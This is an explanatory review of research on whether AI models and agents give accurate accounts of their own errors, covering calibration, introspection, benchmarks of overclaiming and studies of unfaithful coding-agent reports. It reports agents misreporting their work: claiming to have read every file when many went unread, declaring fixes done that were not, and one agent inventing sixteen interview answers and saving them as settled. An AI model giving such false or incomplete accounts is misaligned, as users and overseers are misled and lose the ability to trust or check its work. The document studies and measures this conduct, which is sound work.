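# Can AI models give accurate accounts of their own failures and vulnerabilities?

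## What would count as an accurate account of one's own failure?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by using tools to open files, run commands and browse websites. An agent can work for hours. Most people then read its closing message, and few read its transcript, the full log of its messages, tool calls and tool results. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They describe the closing report as the main account of what changed, both for the programmer and for any later agent that picks up the work.

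A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own behaviour, errors, abilities or weaknesses. To check whether it is accurate, someone has to compare it with the ground truth, meaning an independent record or measurement of what happened.

Suppose a museum asks an agent to copy 4,000 catalogue records into a new database, check that the photograph in each record still opens, and write a short summary. The copying works, but the photograph check times out after 2,600 images. The agent writes in its summary that it has copied all the records and checked all the photographs, and the museum deletes the old database.

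### Five tasks

The agent could have gone wrong at several points before that summary, and researchers test them separately.

The agent first had to notice the problem. The time-out message was in the transcript, but an agent can miss one line among several hundred. Many errors produce no message. A wrong answer to a sum, for example, looks much like a right one. For such errors, the relevant measure is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

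Admitting the problem is a further step, which Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) call failure disclosure in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They measured it mainly on a number puzzle whose answers a program can check exactly. They found that checking an answer, starting a report and completing the admission are separate steps, and a model can succeed at one and fail at another. In their main set-up, which used models far smaller than commercial ones, inserting a paragraph break where a report could begin made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make them any more consistent, so the models apparently did not lack evidence of failure. The experiments also show why silence is hard to interpret, since a model that ends without mentioning its failure may have missed the error or may have registered it and left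 it out.

An agent can also admit that "some checks did not finish" and get the details wrong. Here the agent's task is to describe what happened, and its account can be checked against the transcript. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and used the tool records to establish which files' contents had reached them. They classed an incomplete review as an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an omission if it did not mention the gap, and an overclaim if it explicitly claimed to have covered everything. The museum's agent overclaimed. If it had written only that the records were in the new database, without mentioning photographs, that would have been an omission, and the museum might well still have deleted the old copy.

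Two questions about why the failure happened are easy to confuse: why the photograph check timed out, and why the agent wrote that it had checked images it had never opened. Logs and a second run can usually settle the first. Yang and colleagues give a real example of an explanation that failed such a test. An agent added code to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only when challenged, and found that the routine threw away every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. The programmer could compare that second explanation with the code. An agent's account of its own reasons is much harder to check, since a transcript contains what the agent wrote and did but not the computation behind it.

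Finally, the museum could have asked the agent beforehand where it was likely to fail. The answer would be a claim about how often it fails in different situations, which no single run can confirm or refute. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such predictions by measuring how often models did things like abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, across many situations, and comparing those rates with the ones the models had predicted.

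None of the five tasks requires the work itself to be good. As Yang and colleagues point out, an agent can accurately report an unfinished job. It can also give a false account of a job that succeeded.

### What a model has to go on

A model's account of itself draws first on its training, which included a great deal of text about AI systems, and a fluent self-description can come entirely from that training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because training taught it to. Lindsey calls this statement ungrounded because it does not depend on any inspection of the model itself. A model reporting its failures may likewise recite the typical faults of AI assistants and leave out its own. Blandfort and Pawar found roughly this pattern.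 Even when they showed models the exact test questions, the models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

The context, meaning the text available to the model during the current session, is better evidence. It includes the model's instructions, tool results and its own earlier messages. The museum agent's context included the time-out message. But reading a log takes no special self-knowledge, so a second model or a museum volunteer could have found the message too.

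Researchers disagree about whether a model can also consult its internal states, the patterns of numerical activity that arise while it computes an answer. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recorded the pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Even when the strength and location of the injection were right, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, models from 2025, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. They did so before the concept could have affected their written output, so they cannot have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented the details they added to a correct detection.

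*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) summarises the argument of two critics, Lederman and Mahowald, that models detect that something is odd but don't reliably identify what it is, and often fall back on guessing a common word. Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan accept one minimal case, in which a model correctly inferred its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choice is. They reject another, in which a model described the process behind its own creative writing. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), rates the overall evidence for privileged access (self-knowledge that an outside observer with the same information would lack) as mixed.

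A model cannot read its own weights. It computes with them, but they are not part of the text it receives. Reading them might not help much anyway, because on Blandfort and Pawar's interpretation, a tendency such as skipping a check after one in five time-outs exists only in how the model behaves over many runs and is not written down anywhere as a fact.

A model also doesn't remember earlier sessions by itself. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session in the company's service for running agents starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends. A developer can attach a memory store, a collection of text files that the agent reads and writes. If the museum opened a new session the next morning and asked what had gone wrong, the agent would know only what had been saved, which might be its own false summary. A proper record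 helps. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their behaviour better after seeing their own measured history, though a separate model given the same history did better still.

### Scoring self-reports

One false summary is easy to judge, but judging a model requires many runs, including some in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs, of which 100 fail. It reports 60 of those failures, but also reports failure in 45 runs that succeeded.

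| | Model admits failure | Model reports success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run failed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Run succeeded | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

In testing terms, the 45 wrong confessions are false positives and the 40 unadmitted failures are false negatives. The model admits 60% of its failures (60 of 100), and 57% of its confessions are correct (60 of 105). Its overall accuracy is 91.5% (60 + 855 = 915 correct reports out of 1,000).

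That last figure is less impressive when compared with the score of a model that always reports success. Such a model scores 90% because it is right about all 900 successful runs, even though it never reports a failure. Overall accuracy hardly separates the two models because only 100 of the 1,000 runs failed, so how a model reports those failures has little effect on its score.

How much a reader should trust each kind of report also depends on the base rate, the share of runs that fail. The first model admits 60% of its failures and wrongly reports failure in 5% of its successes. If those rates stay the same but half of the 1,000 runs fail, 92% of its reports of failure are correct, but 30% of its reports of success are false, up from 4.5% before. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs fail, about nine in ten of its reports of failure are wrong.

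Base rates in real tests can be far from the 10% in the example. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, so a model that always claimed full coverage would have been right in 32.1% of them.

Some of the best-designed studies measure only the top row of the table, where something has failed. Feng and colleagues calculate how often models disclose failure, counting only failed attempts. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models only tasks in which a tool had already failed, such as a crashed test run, and counted how often the reply claimed success anyway. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether instructions that make a model more candid also make it report failure on work it has completed, because they had no matching tasks in which the tool worked. A model that reported failure after every run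 would score very well on the main measure in both studies.

Models sometimes make false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how often this happened for four traits, including inventing citations and self-promotion. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to each trait on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although it had not been trained to have any of them. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of these confessions may have been at least partly true, though they were scored as false, since a model can invent citations without being trained to.

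### Mistakes and lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inaccuracy from lying. A model is inaccurate when it believes something false, and it lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending the receiver to take it as true. By this distinction, the museum agent's summary was an honest mistake if the agent misread the time-out as the normal end of the check, but a lie if it registered that 1,400 photographs remained and wrote "all checked" so that the museum would accept the job.

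Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean only the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. They ask the model neutral questions several times, and where the answers vary, they record no belief and therefore no lie. The museum's agent might also have had no belief about the photographs. Perhaps it wrote "all checked" because summaries of finished jobs tend to end like that. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) extends the distinction to self-reports, on the grounds that a model's claims about its confidence, reasoning and abilities can all mislead with or without a goal behind them.

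The method suits questions such as the US poverty rate in 2020, one of the benchmark's examples, but it fits an agent's run less well. A later question can show what the model now infers from the transcript, but hardly what it "believed" when it wrote the summary. The benchmark also covers only explicit falsehoods, so it would not count an agent that kept quiet about the photographs. Smyth and colleagues avoid having to establish what the model believed by leaving intent out of their definition, which counts a report as an overclaim if the agent's own transcript contradicts it. Their count may therefore mix mistakes with lies. This loses information that would help a developer, since better checking might fix a mistake, whereas a lie would point to a problem in what training rewards. The distinction makes no difference to the museum, which acted on a false account and has lost any photographs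 that failed to copy.

### Flaws in the model and flaws in other software

A "vulnerability" is a flaw in software or in a model that someone could exploit to cause harm, so the word covers both a model's own flaws and those it finds in programs other people wrote. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prefers "flaw" as the broad term for conditions or behaviours that let an AI system violate a safety or security policy, and reserves "vulnerability" for threats to software, as security professionals use it. A model that reveals private data when a web page contains hidden instructions has a flaw of its own, while one that spots a missing safety check in an image library's source code has found a flaw in someone else's program.

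A vulnerability report is a written account of such a flaw. According to OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, it should contain enough detail for the recipient to reproduce the problem. The report normally goes first to the software's vendor or someone responsible for maintaining the project, who checks the claim. Under coordinated disclosure, the recipient also has time to prepare a fix before the details become public.

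Skill at finding flaws in software is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Source code is text, so a model can hold the relevant part in its context, and a maintainer can run the program to check the claim. But a model can't read about its own weaknesses unless someone has tested it and supplied the results. The reverse inference fails too, since a model with only a generic idea of its own faults may still read code very well. Both kinds of report need an honest description of the work. An agent that reports a test it never ran misleads a maintainer, just as it misled the museum, even if the flaw it describes is real.

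## Can a model tell when its own answer is wrong?

Suppose the museum now asks a model to fill in the missing dates of 1,000 paintings from memory. Some of the dates will be wrong, but there will be no error message like the time-out that showed the photograph check was unfinished. The museum doesn't want to look up all 1,000 dates, so it needs the model to indicate which ones may be wrong.

### Calibration

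The model gives a confidence with each date, and a curator eventually checks them all, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Dates | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 60% | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 30% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the dates it gives with 90% confidence are correct. This model is overconfident at every level. Its average confidence is 69%, but 60% of its answers are correct. Researchers usually summarize this with the "expected calibration error", which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each row. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

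Good calibration alone would not help the museum much. A model that assigned 60% confidence to every date would have a calibration error of zero, but the curator couldn't tell which 400 dates were wrong. The overconfident model is more useful, because the curator can start with the 200 dates at 30% and find 150 mistakes among them. Researchers separately measure how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. They compare random pairs of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random would score 50% on average, and the model in the table scores 74%.

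The simplest way to learn how confident a model is in its answer is to ask it. But its reply may be as generic as its other descriptions of itself. If the question was about Dutch painting, for example, the model's stated confidence may reflect only how sure people usually sound about that subject.

Another way is to read the model's token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model produces text by giving every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can see how the model divided its probability between A, B, C and D. This is harder with free-text answers, since a model can phrase the same date in several ways, and some companies do not release their models' probabilities at all. Ackerman (2025) points out in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that the model itself can't look up these probabilities because they are calculated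 after its final layer, although it might have access to an earlier signal that correlates with them.

Researchers can also let the model leave a question blank or pass it to someone else, and record when it does so instead of relying on its statements. This is close to what the museum wants, but whether the model leaves a blank also depends on its general tendency to skip questions.

### Early tests of self-correction

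In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that when large models answered multiple-choice questions, the probabilities they assigned to their answers were fairly close to how often those answers were right. They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates helped distinguish true answers from false ones, and they improved when the model first saw several other answers it had produced to the same question.

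Later work found that models were much worse at using such knowledge to correct their answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their solutions to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled, and their scores sometimes fell because they replaced right answers with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also explained that some earlier studies had reported better results because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model didn't have to judge for itself whether its answer was right.

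Tyen and colleagues (2024) tested finding an error separately from fixing it, and found that the main obstacle was finding it. When given step-by-step solutions and asked for the first mistaken step, models often failed to identify it, even in unambiguous cases. They could usually improve the solution once told where the mistake was.

Those experiments used models that had little or no training in checking their own work. Since then developers have trained "reasoning models", which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. DeepSeek's researchers reported in early 2025 that one such model began to go back over its earlier steps after training that rewarded correct final answers to problems a program could check. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore a poor guide to current models in mathematics and programming. It is less clear how far the improvement extends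 to questions like the date of a painting, because reasoning at length can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### Predicted and actual scores

Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and chatbots to predict how well they would do on tasks such as answering trivia questions, forecasting American football games and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Afterwards, both groups estimated how well they had done. Both were overconfident at first. The people then lowered their estimates after a poor performance, while the chatbots tended, if anything, to raise theirs.

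Gemini did worst on the sketches. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as the human participants.

The researchers tested old models, collecting data over two years from successive versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini) and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. Google dropped the Bard name in early 2024, so some of the results come from systems more than two and a half years old. The Gemini figures also concern a task at which that model was almost useless. An estimate of the total score is not quite what the museum needs either, because a model could correctly estimate that it had got 600 of 1,000 dates right without being able to identify which 600.

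### Testing self-knowledge without asking for it

Ackerman's experiments deal with individual questions and do not rely on what models say about themselves. He borrowed the idea from animal research, in which an animal can decline a trial when it is unsure.

In his "Delegate Game", a model first took a baseline test. The questions came from two sets, one of difficult science problems and one of obscure facts, each used in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. The model then saw each question again and could either answer it or hand it to a teammate, whose results on other questions it had already seen. The goal was to get as many right answers as possible between them. A model that could tell which questions it would get wrong would hand over the ones it had failed at baseline.

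A model might play well without knowing anything about itself, because hard questions often look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for features such as subject, question length and, for the science problems, human ratings of difficulty. He tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 with its reasoning mode off.

Many models did delegate the questions they had got wrong at baseline more often than these features could explain, and newer models generally did better. But the effect was small, and no model scored above about 0.3 on any of the four question sets, on a scale where 1 would mean a perfect match between delegation and baseline errors. This was partly because the models' uncertainty was often a poor guide to their errors. Where token probabilities were available, a right answer had a higher probability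 than a wrong one in only 50% to 75% of random pairs. When Ackerman compared delegation with baseline uncertainty instead of baseline errors, the best score rose to nearly 0.5, so models were making some use of their uncertainty.

Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were also misleading. For example, several models tended to hand over questions with numerical answers even though they had done better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well enough for its team to outscore the stronger partner working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

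A second game tested whether a model could anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its usual answer should avoid giving it. Because even a small change in wording can alter an answer, he compared the results with a version in which he told the model only that its response had been "lost in transmission".

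Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as much as they should have. Some may have done so without any self-knowledge, for instance by answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that none of Ackerman's alternative explanations could account for. All three came from OpenAI, so he suspected that the later stages of training matter as well as size.

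Ackerman's results support a modest form of self-knowledge, but he could not rule out every surface clue as an explanation. Some developers may also have trained their models to recognise the kinds of question they tend to get wrong. The newest model he tested is more than a year old, and the trend across releases suggests that current models would do better. However, he did not think the models he tested were clearly on course to use this knowledge well.

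Misleading context can make it harder for a model to tell when its answer is wrong. In experiments with several open models on factual questions, correct background information raised both accuracy and confidence, while misleading information often left the models confidently wrong. This is a particular problem for agents, because their earlier output becomes part of the context. If the museum's model misattributes a painting early in the job, the mistake may later make it more confident about a wrong date.

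The same researchers also built a detector to predict whether a response was reliable. It used the uncertainty of individual tokens to pick out the most informative parts of the response, then combined the model's internal activity at those points. This improved the detection of unreliable answers. A model's internal activity can therefore contain evidence of an error that its answer does not reveal. But an outside program found that evidence, and the result does not show that the model could have used it to express doubt in its answer.

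### Guessing and leaving blanks

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that the laboratories that train models to do well on such tests also lose nothing when their models guess. The firm's test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, deducts points for wrong answers. When the firm introduced it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

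The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it didn't know, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's figures from late October were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

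The rate depends both on how well a model knows its limits and on how sure it has to be before it answers, so it can't show that the Gemini models know their limits and GPT-6.2 Astra does not. In the example of the museum's model, the model's knowledge and its confidence in each date are the same in every row below, and only the rule for leaving a blank changes.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Blank | Hallucination rate |
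|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| Answer at 60% confidence or more | 550 | 250 | 200 | 56% |
| Answer only at 90% confidence | 400 | 100 | 500 | 17% |

The rate falls from 100% to 17% although the model has learned nothing about itself. The stricter rules also have a drawback, since under the last one the museum loses 200 dates that the model would have got right.

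The best rule depends on how bad a mistake is. If a wrong date loses no points, the model should answer everything. If a wrong date loses as many points as a right one earns, the model should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. The second and third rules then both score 300 points, because the dates answered under only one of them are right exactly half the time. A museum that prints its dates in a catalogue might want an even stricter rule.

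Real models also differ in how readily they hand over questions. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the two games, found that Grok 3 had significant knowledge of its own limits on all four question sets but handed over far too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash handed over too few. The Delegate Game could separate knowledge from caution because the baseline test had already shown which questions each model could answer. Without such a baseline, a hallucination rate can't show whether a model left blank the questions it would have got wrong.

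A model that left every question blank would have a rate of zero. On an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from this autumn, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with limited knowledge, had the lowest rate, at 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

The hallucination rate also doesn't measure how many wrong answers a user will get. A model that answers 65% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 21% of all questions. A model that answers only 20% correctly and guesses on 25% of the rest gives a wrong answer to 20%. Users would therefore get about the same number of wrong answers from each model, even though their hallucination rates are 59% and 25%.

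Comparisons over time or between tests also need care. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in late October, removing questions that had become too easy or had already been public, so rates from before and after the change may not be comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the 59% rate, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure contradicts the 59%, which comes from a later model, a different set of questions and a calculation that excludes the model's correct answers.

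The differences between the models still matter to users. When each model is asked questions it cannot answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra is much more likely than Gemini 4 Argon to invent an answer. It is unclear how much of this difference a developer could change simply by making a model more cautious.

### A model that overturned its own conclusion

A model answering quiz questions gets one attempt and can't do research, but in a long investigation it can test its conclusions against the material in front of it. In July 2026, Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published *Sol Searching*, a test of whether models can keep such an investigation reliable when new evidence contradicts their conclusions. Red Sky Alliance reposted the report as *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*.

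They built the test from a case they had already worked on, fast16, which is malicious software from 2005 that tampered with engineering simulations. Several earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had tried to analyse it on their own. At best, the models concluded that it was a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and got no further. Most human experts had made the same plausible mistake at first.

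The new test had eight stages, each adding more files or evidence. GPT-5.5 never got past the first. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 went further but tended to declare a stage ready while visible defects remained. All three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in 2026, completed the test.

In one of those runs, the model found that some of the rules fast16 used to recognise its target also matched parts of two unrelated engineering programs. It proposed that fast16 might be a harmless tool for making old software compatible rather than a means of sabotage. The matches were real, and the human researchers had noticed similar ones. The model then checked whether the matches led to a meaningful series of changes, and found that they did in the suspected target but produced only scattered fragments in the other two programs. It withdrew its theory, kept the valid measurements, and labelled that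 line of work as rejected so that later stages would not build on it.

In the successful runs, the model traced which other conclusions depended on the mistake, corrected the files that later work would use, and ran a check that could have proved the new version wrong too. Other models also found errors and revised their work, but did not keep doing so throughout the project.

The case is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result, which concerned models with no outside feedback, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the programs themselves and could run tests on them. The test also helped the model, since one stage asked models to examine those same two programs and recognise that they were unsuitable targets. People helped too, by deciding when to release new evidence, pointing out blind spots and reviewing the work at important moments. The model declared some stages finished before a later review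 found serious problems, so its closing statements were not reliable even in runs that ended well.

Each model was run only a few times, and SecurityBrief reports that SentinelOne evaluates models as part of OpenAI's cyber defence initiative. But the result no longer comes from only one company's model family. By September, SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reported that two of six model families had completed the test, though both made real errors along the way.

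### Errors the model believes

When a model believes a wrong date and is asked whether it has made any mistakes, it judges the date with the same knowledge that produced it. If it gives the same wrong year every time, it will confirm the error on each review, and its report that it found no mistakes will be sincere, in the limited sense of belief that Ren and colleagues use. More candour would not expose the error, which may be why training models to confess has helped less with factual errors than with deliberate shortcuts.

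Some wrong dates fall between the two. If the model gives 1642 on one attempt and 1658 on the next, it has some evidence that it is guessing, and it could report that. In the museum's first table, the 150 wrong dates at 30% confidence are probably of this kind. The 100 wrong dates at 90% are harder to flag because the model can't distinguish them from the 400 right dates at the same confidence. It could flag them only by flagging all 500, and four out of five of those warnings would be false.

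To find those 100, the model or the curator needs evidence from outside the model's memory, such as a museum register or a dated letter. GPT-5.6 Sol had such evidence when it dropped its compatibility theory. Without it, a second review by the same model mostly tests whether the model repeats its earlier judgment.

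## Do AI agents report truthfully what they did and left undone?

The museum's wrong dates were hard to find because the model had only its memory to check them against. An agent's report on its own work should be the easiest kind of self-report to get right, and is the easiest to check, because there is a transcript of what the agent did. If the agent writes that it opened all 4,000 photographs, the transcript shows which ones it opened. Much of the transcript is normally still in the agent's context when it writes the summary, so it can check its claims before reporting them. An outsider can also compare the summary with the transcript, often with a simple program.

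### Claims to have read every file

The file reviews mentioned earlier come from OverclaimBench, a test that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026. It has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing a company's cloud infrastructure (100), deciding whether a payments program is ready for release (221), vetting a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and planning a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519). Each prompt asked for a short brief and an account of how the agent had scoped its review. The researchers did not break any tools or hide any files, and they made sure that every collection would fit within the context window of each commercial model.

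They ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 of a possible 1,200 runs.

A program counted a file as touched if a tool result contained at least one line found only in that file. Either the main agent or a subagent, a helper given part of the job by the main agent, could have read the line. Seeing the file's name was not enough. The test is very lenient, because an agent could pass it by reading one such line in each file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

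Runs in which the agent touched every file needed no further judgment. For the others, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and written brief with the list of untouched files and classified the account as an admission, an omission or an overclaim. The researchers later had it judge each case eight times. All eight verdicts were the same in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or had only failed to mention the untouched files.

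Agents touched every file in 366 runs. Of the other 774 runs, they claimed a complete review in 409, did not mention the skipped files in 213 and admitted skipping them in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, so agents misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed full coverage | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
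|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
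| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Models with similar totals can differ in how they report their work. When Grok-4.6 left files unread, it usually didn't mention them. Claude Opus 5 always made a statement about its coverage, but that statement was false more than half the time.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra accurately wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program, but didn't mention that it had seen the contents of only 136. Compiling a file doesn't show an agent what is in it. In another run, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its review.

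The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs where they falsely claimed full coverage, against 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. This is mostly because the agents hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap, but their users knew that someone still had to look at the rest.

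In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to use subagents in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but those reviews were less likely to come with a warning, and the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The rise came mainly from the Claude models, since the GPT models were above 90% with or without subagents. Because fewer reviews were incomplete, the share of all runs that misled the user still fell, from about 46% without subagents to about 31% with them.

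These rates should not be applied to agents' work in general. They come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Reports from real coding sessions

The best evidence on ordinary work comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study comparing 435 work reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions with the conversation and tool records that preceded each report. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the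 records could support.

To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, the researchers used a different set of cases. They looked for sessions in which a user had objected to something in a report and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims from these sessions:

| Kind of claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count | 13.3% |
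| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% |
| Work or results credited to the wrong file, source or version | 8.3% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fell into two categories.

Starting from admitted errors gave the researchers clear examples but left out every error that no user noticed. Users may notice overstated success more easily than a wrong count, since they find out that a program doesn't work when they try it. The 69.3% therefore describes the errors that users caught, and can't be combined with the 37.24% to work out how many reports in the random sample overstated success.

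The database repair described earlier is a typical case of overstated success, because the user still got errors about missing tables afterwards. The agent had changed the code but had not checked that any table existed. It treated the code change as proof that the repair had worked. A faithful report would have said that the new code was in place but that nobody had restarted the server yet.

Many of the other cases also combine real work with a false conclusion. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, based on a health check of the previous version. A user who glanced at the passing tests or the health check would have found nothing wrong. On average, sorting out such a claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent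 time, although half of the cases took less than six minutes.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, including sessions from SWE-chat. They used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported the state of its work, usually by declaring success too early. That percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false.

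The same caution applies to Tang and colleagues' finding about change over time. Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent, but the share that concerned inaccurate reports grew. If, for example, complaints fell from 10 to 5 per hundred messages and complaints about false reports fell from 2 to 1.25, the share would rise from 20% to 25% even though there were fewer complaints about false reports. The growth was statistically clear only when all sessions were pooled, and not when agents built into a code editor and agents run from a command line were analyzed separately. Command-line agents drew proportionally more complaints about false reports and became more common in the later data, which may account for part of the trend.

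Complaints are also likely to miss some of the worst cases. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed 73 experienced users descriptions of agent failures and asked how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. The users thought the failures they rated as more serious would be harder to notice. The descriptions were drawn from Reddit posts reporting 6,623 failures, of which 10.3% involved agents claiming actions they had never taken.

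*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which also used SWE-chat, found a much lower figure, with severe "overselling" in 1.8% of sessions. It counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live under a false report. In one flagrant case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but its tool for asking questions was broken and all sixteen answers came back empty. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved them in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The user found out only after reading the summary and wondering where the answers had come from.

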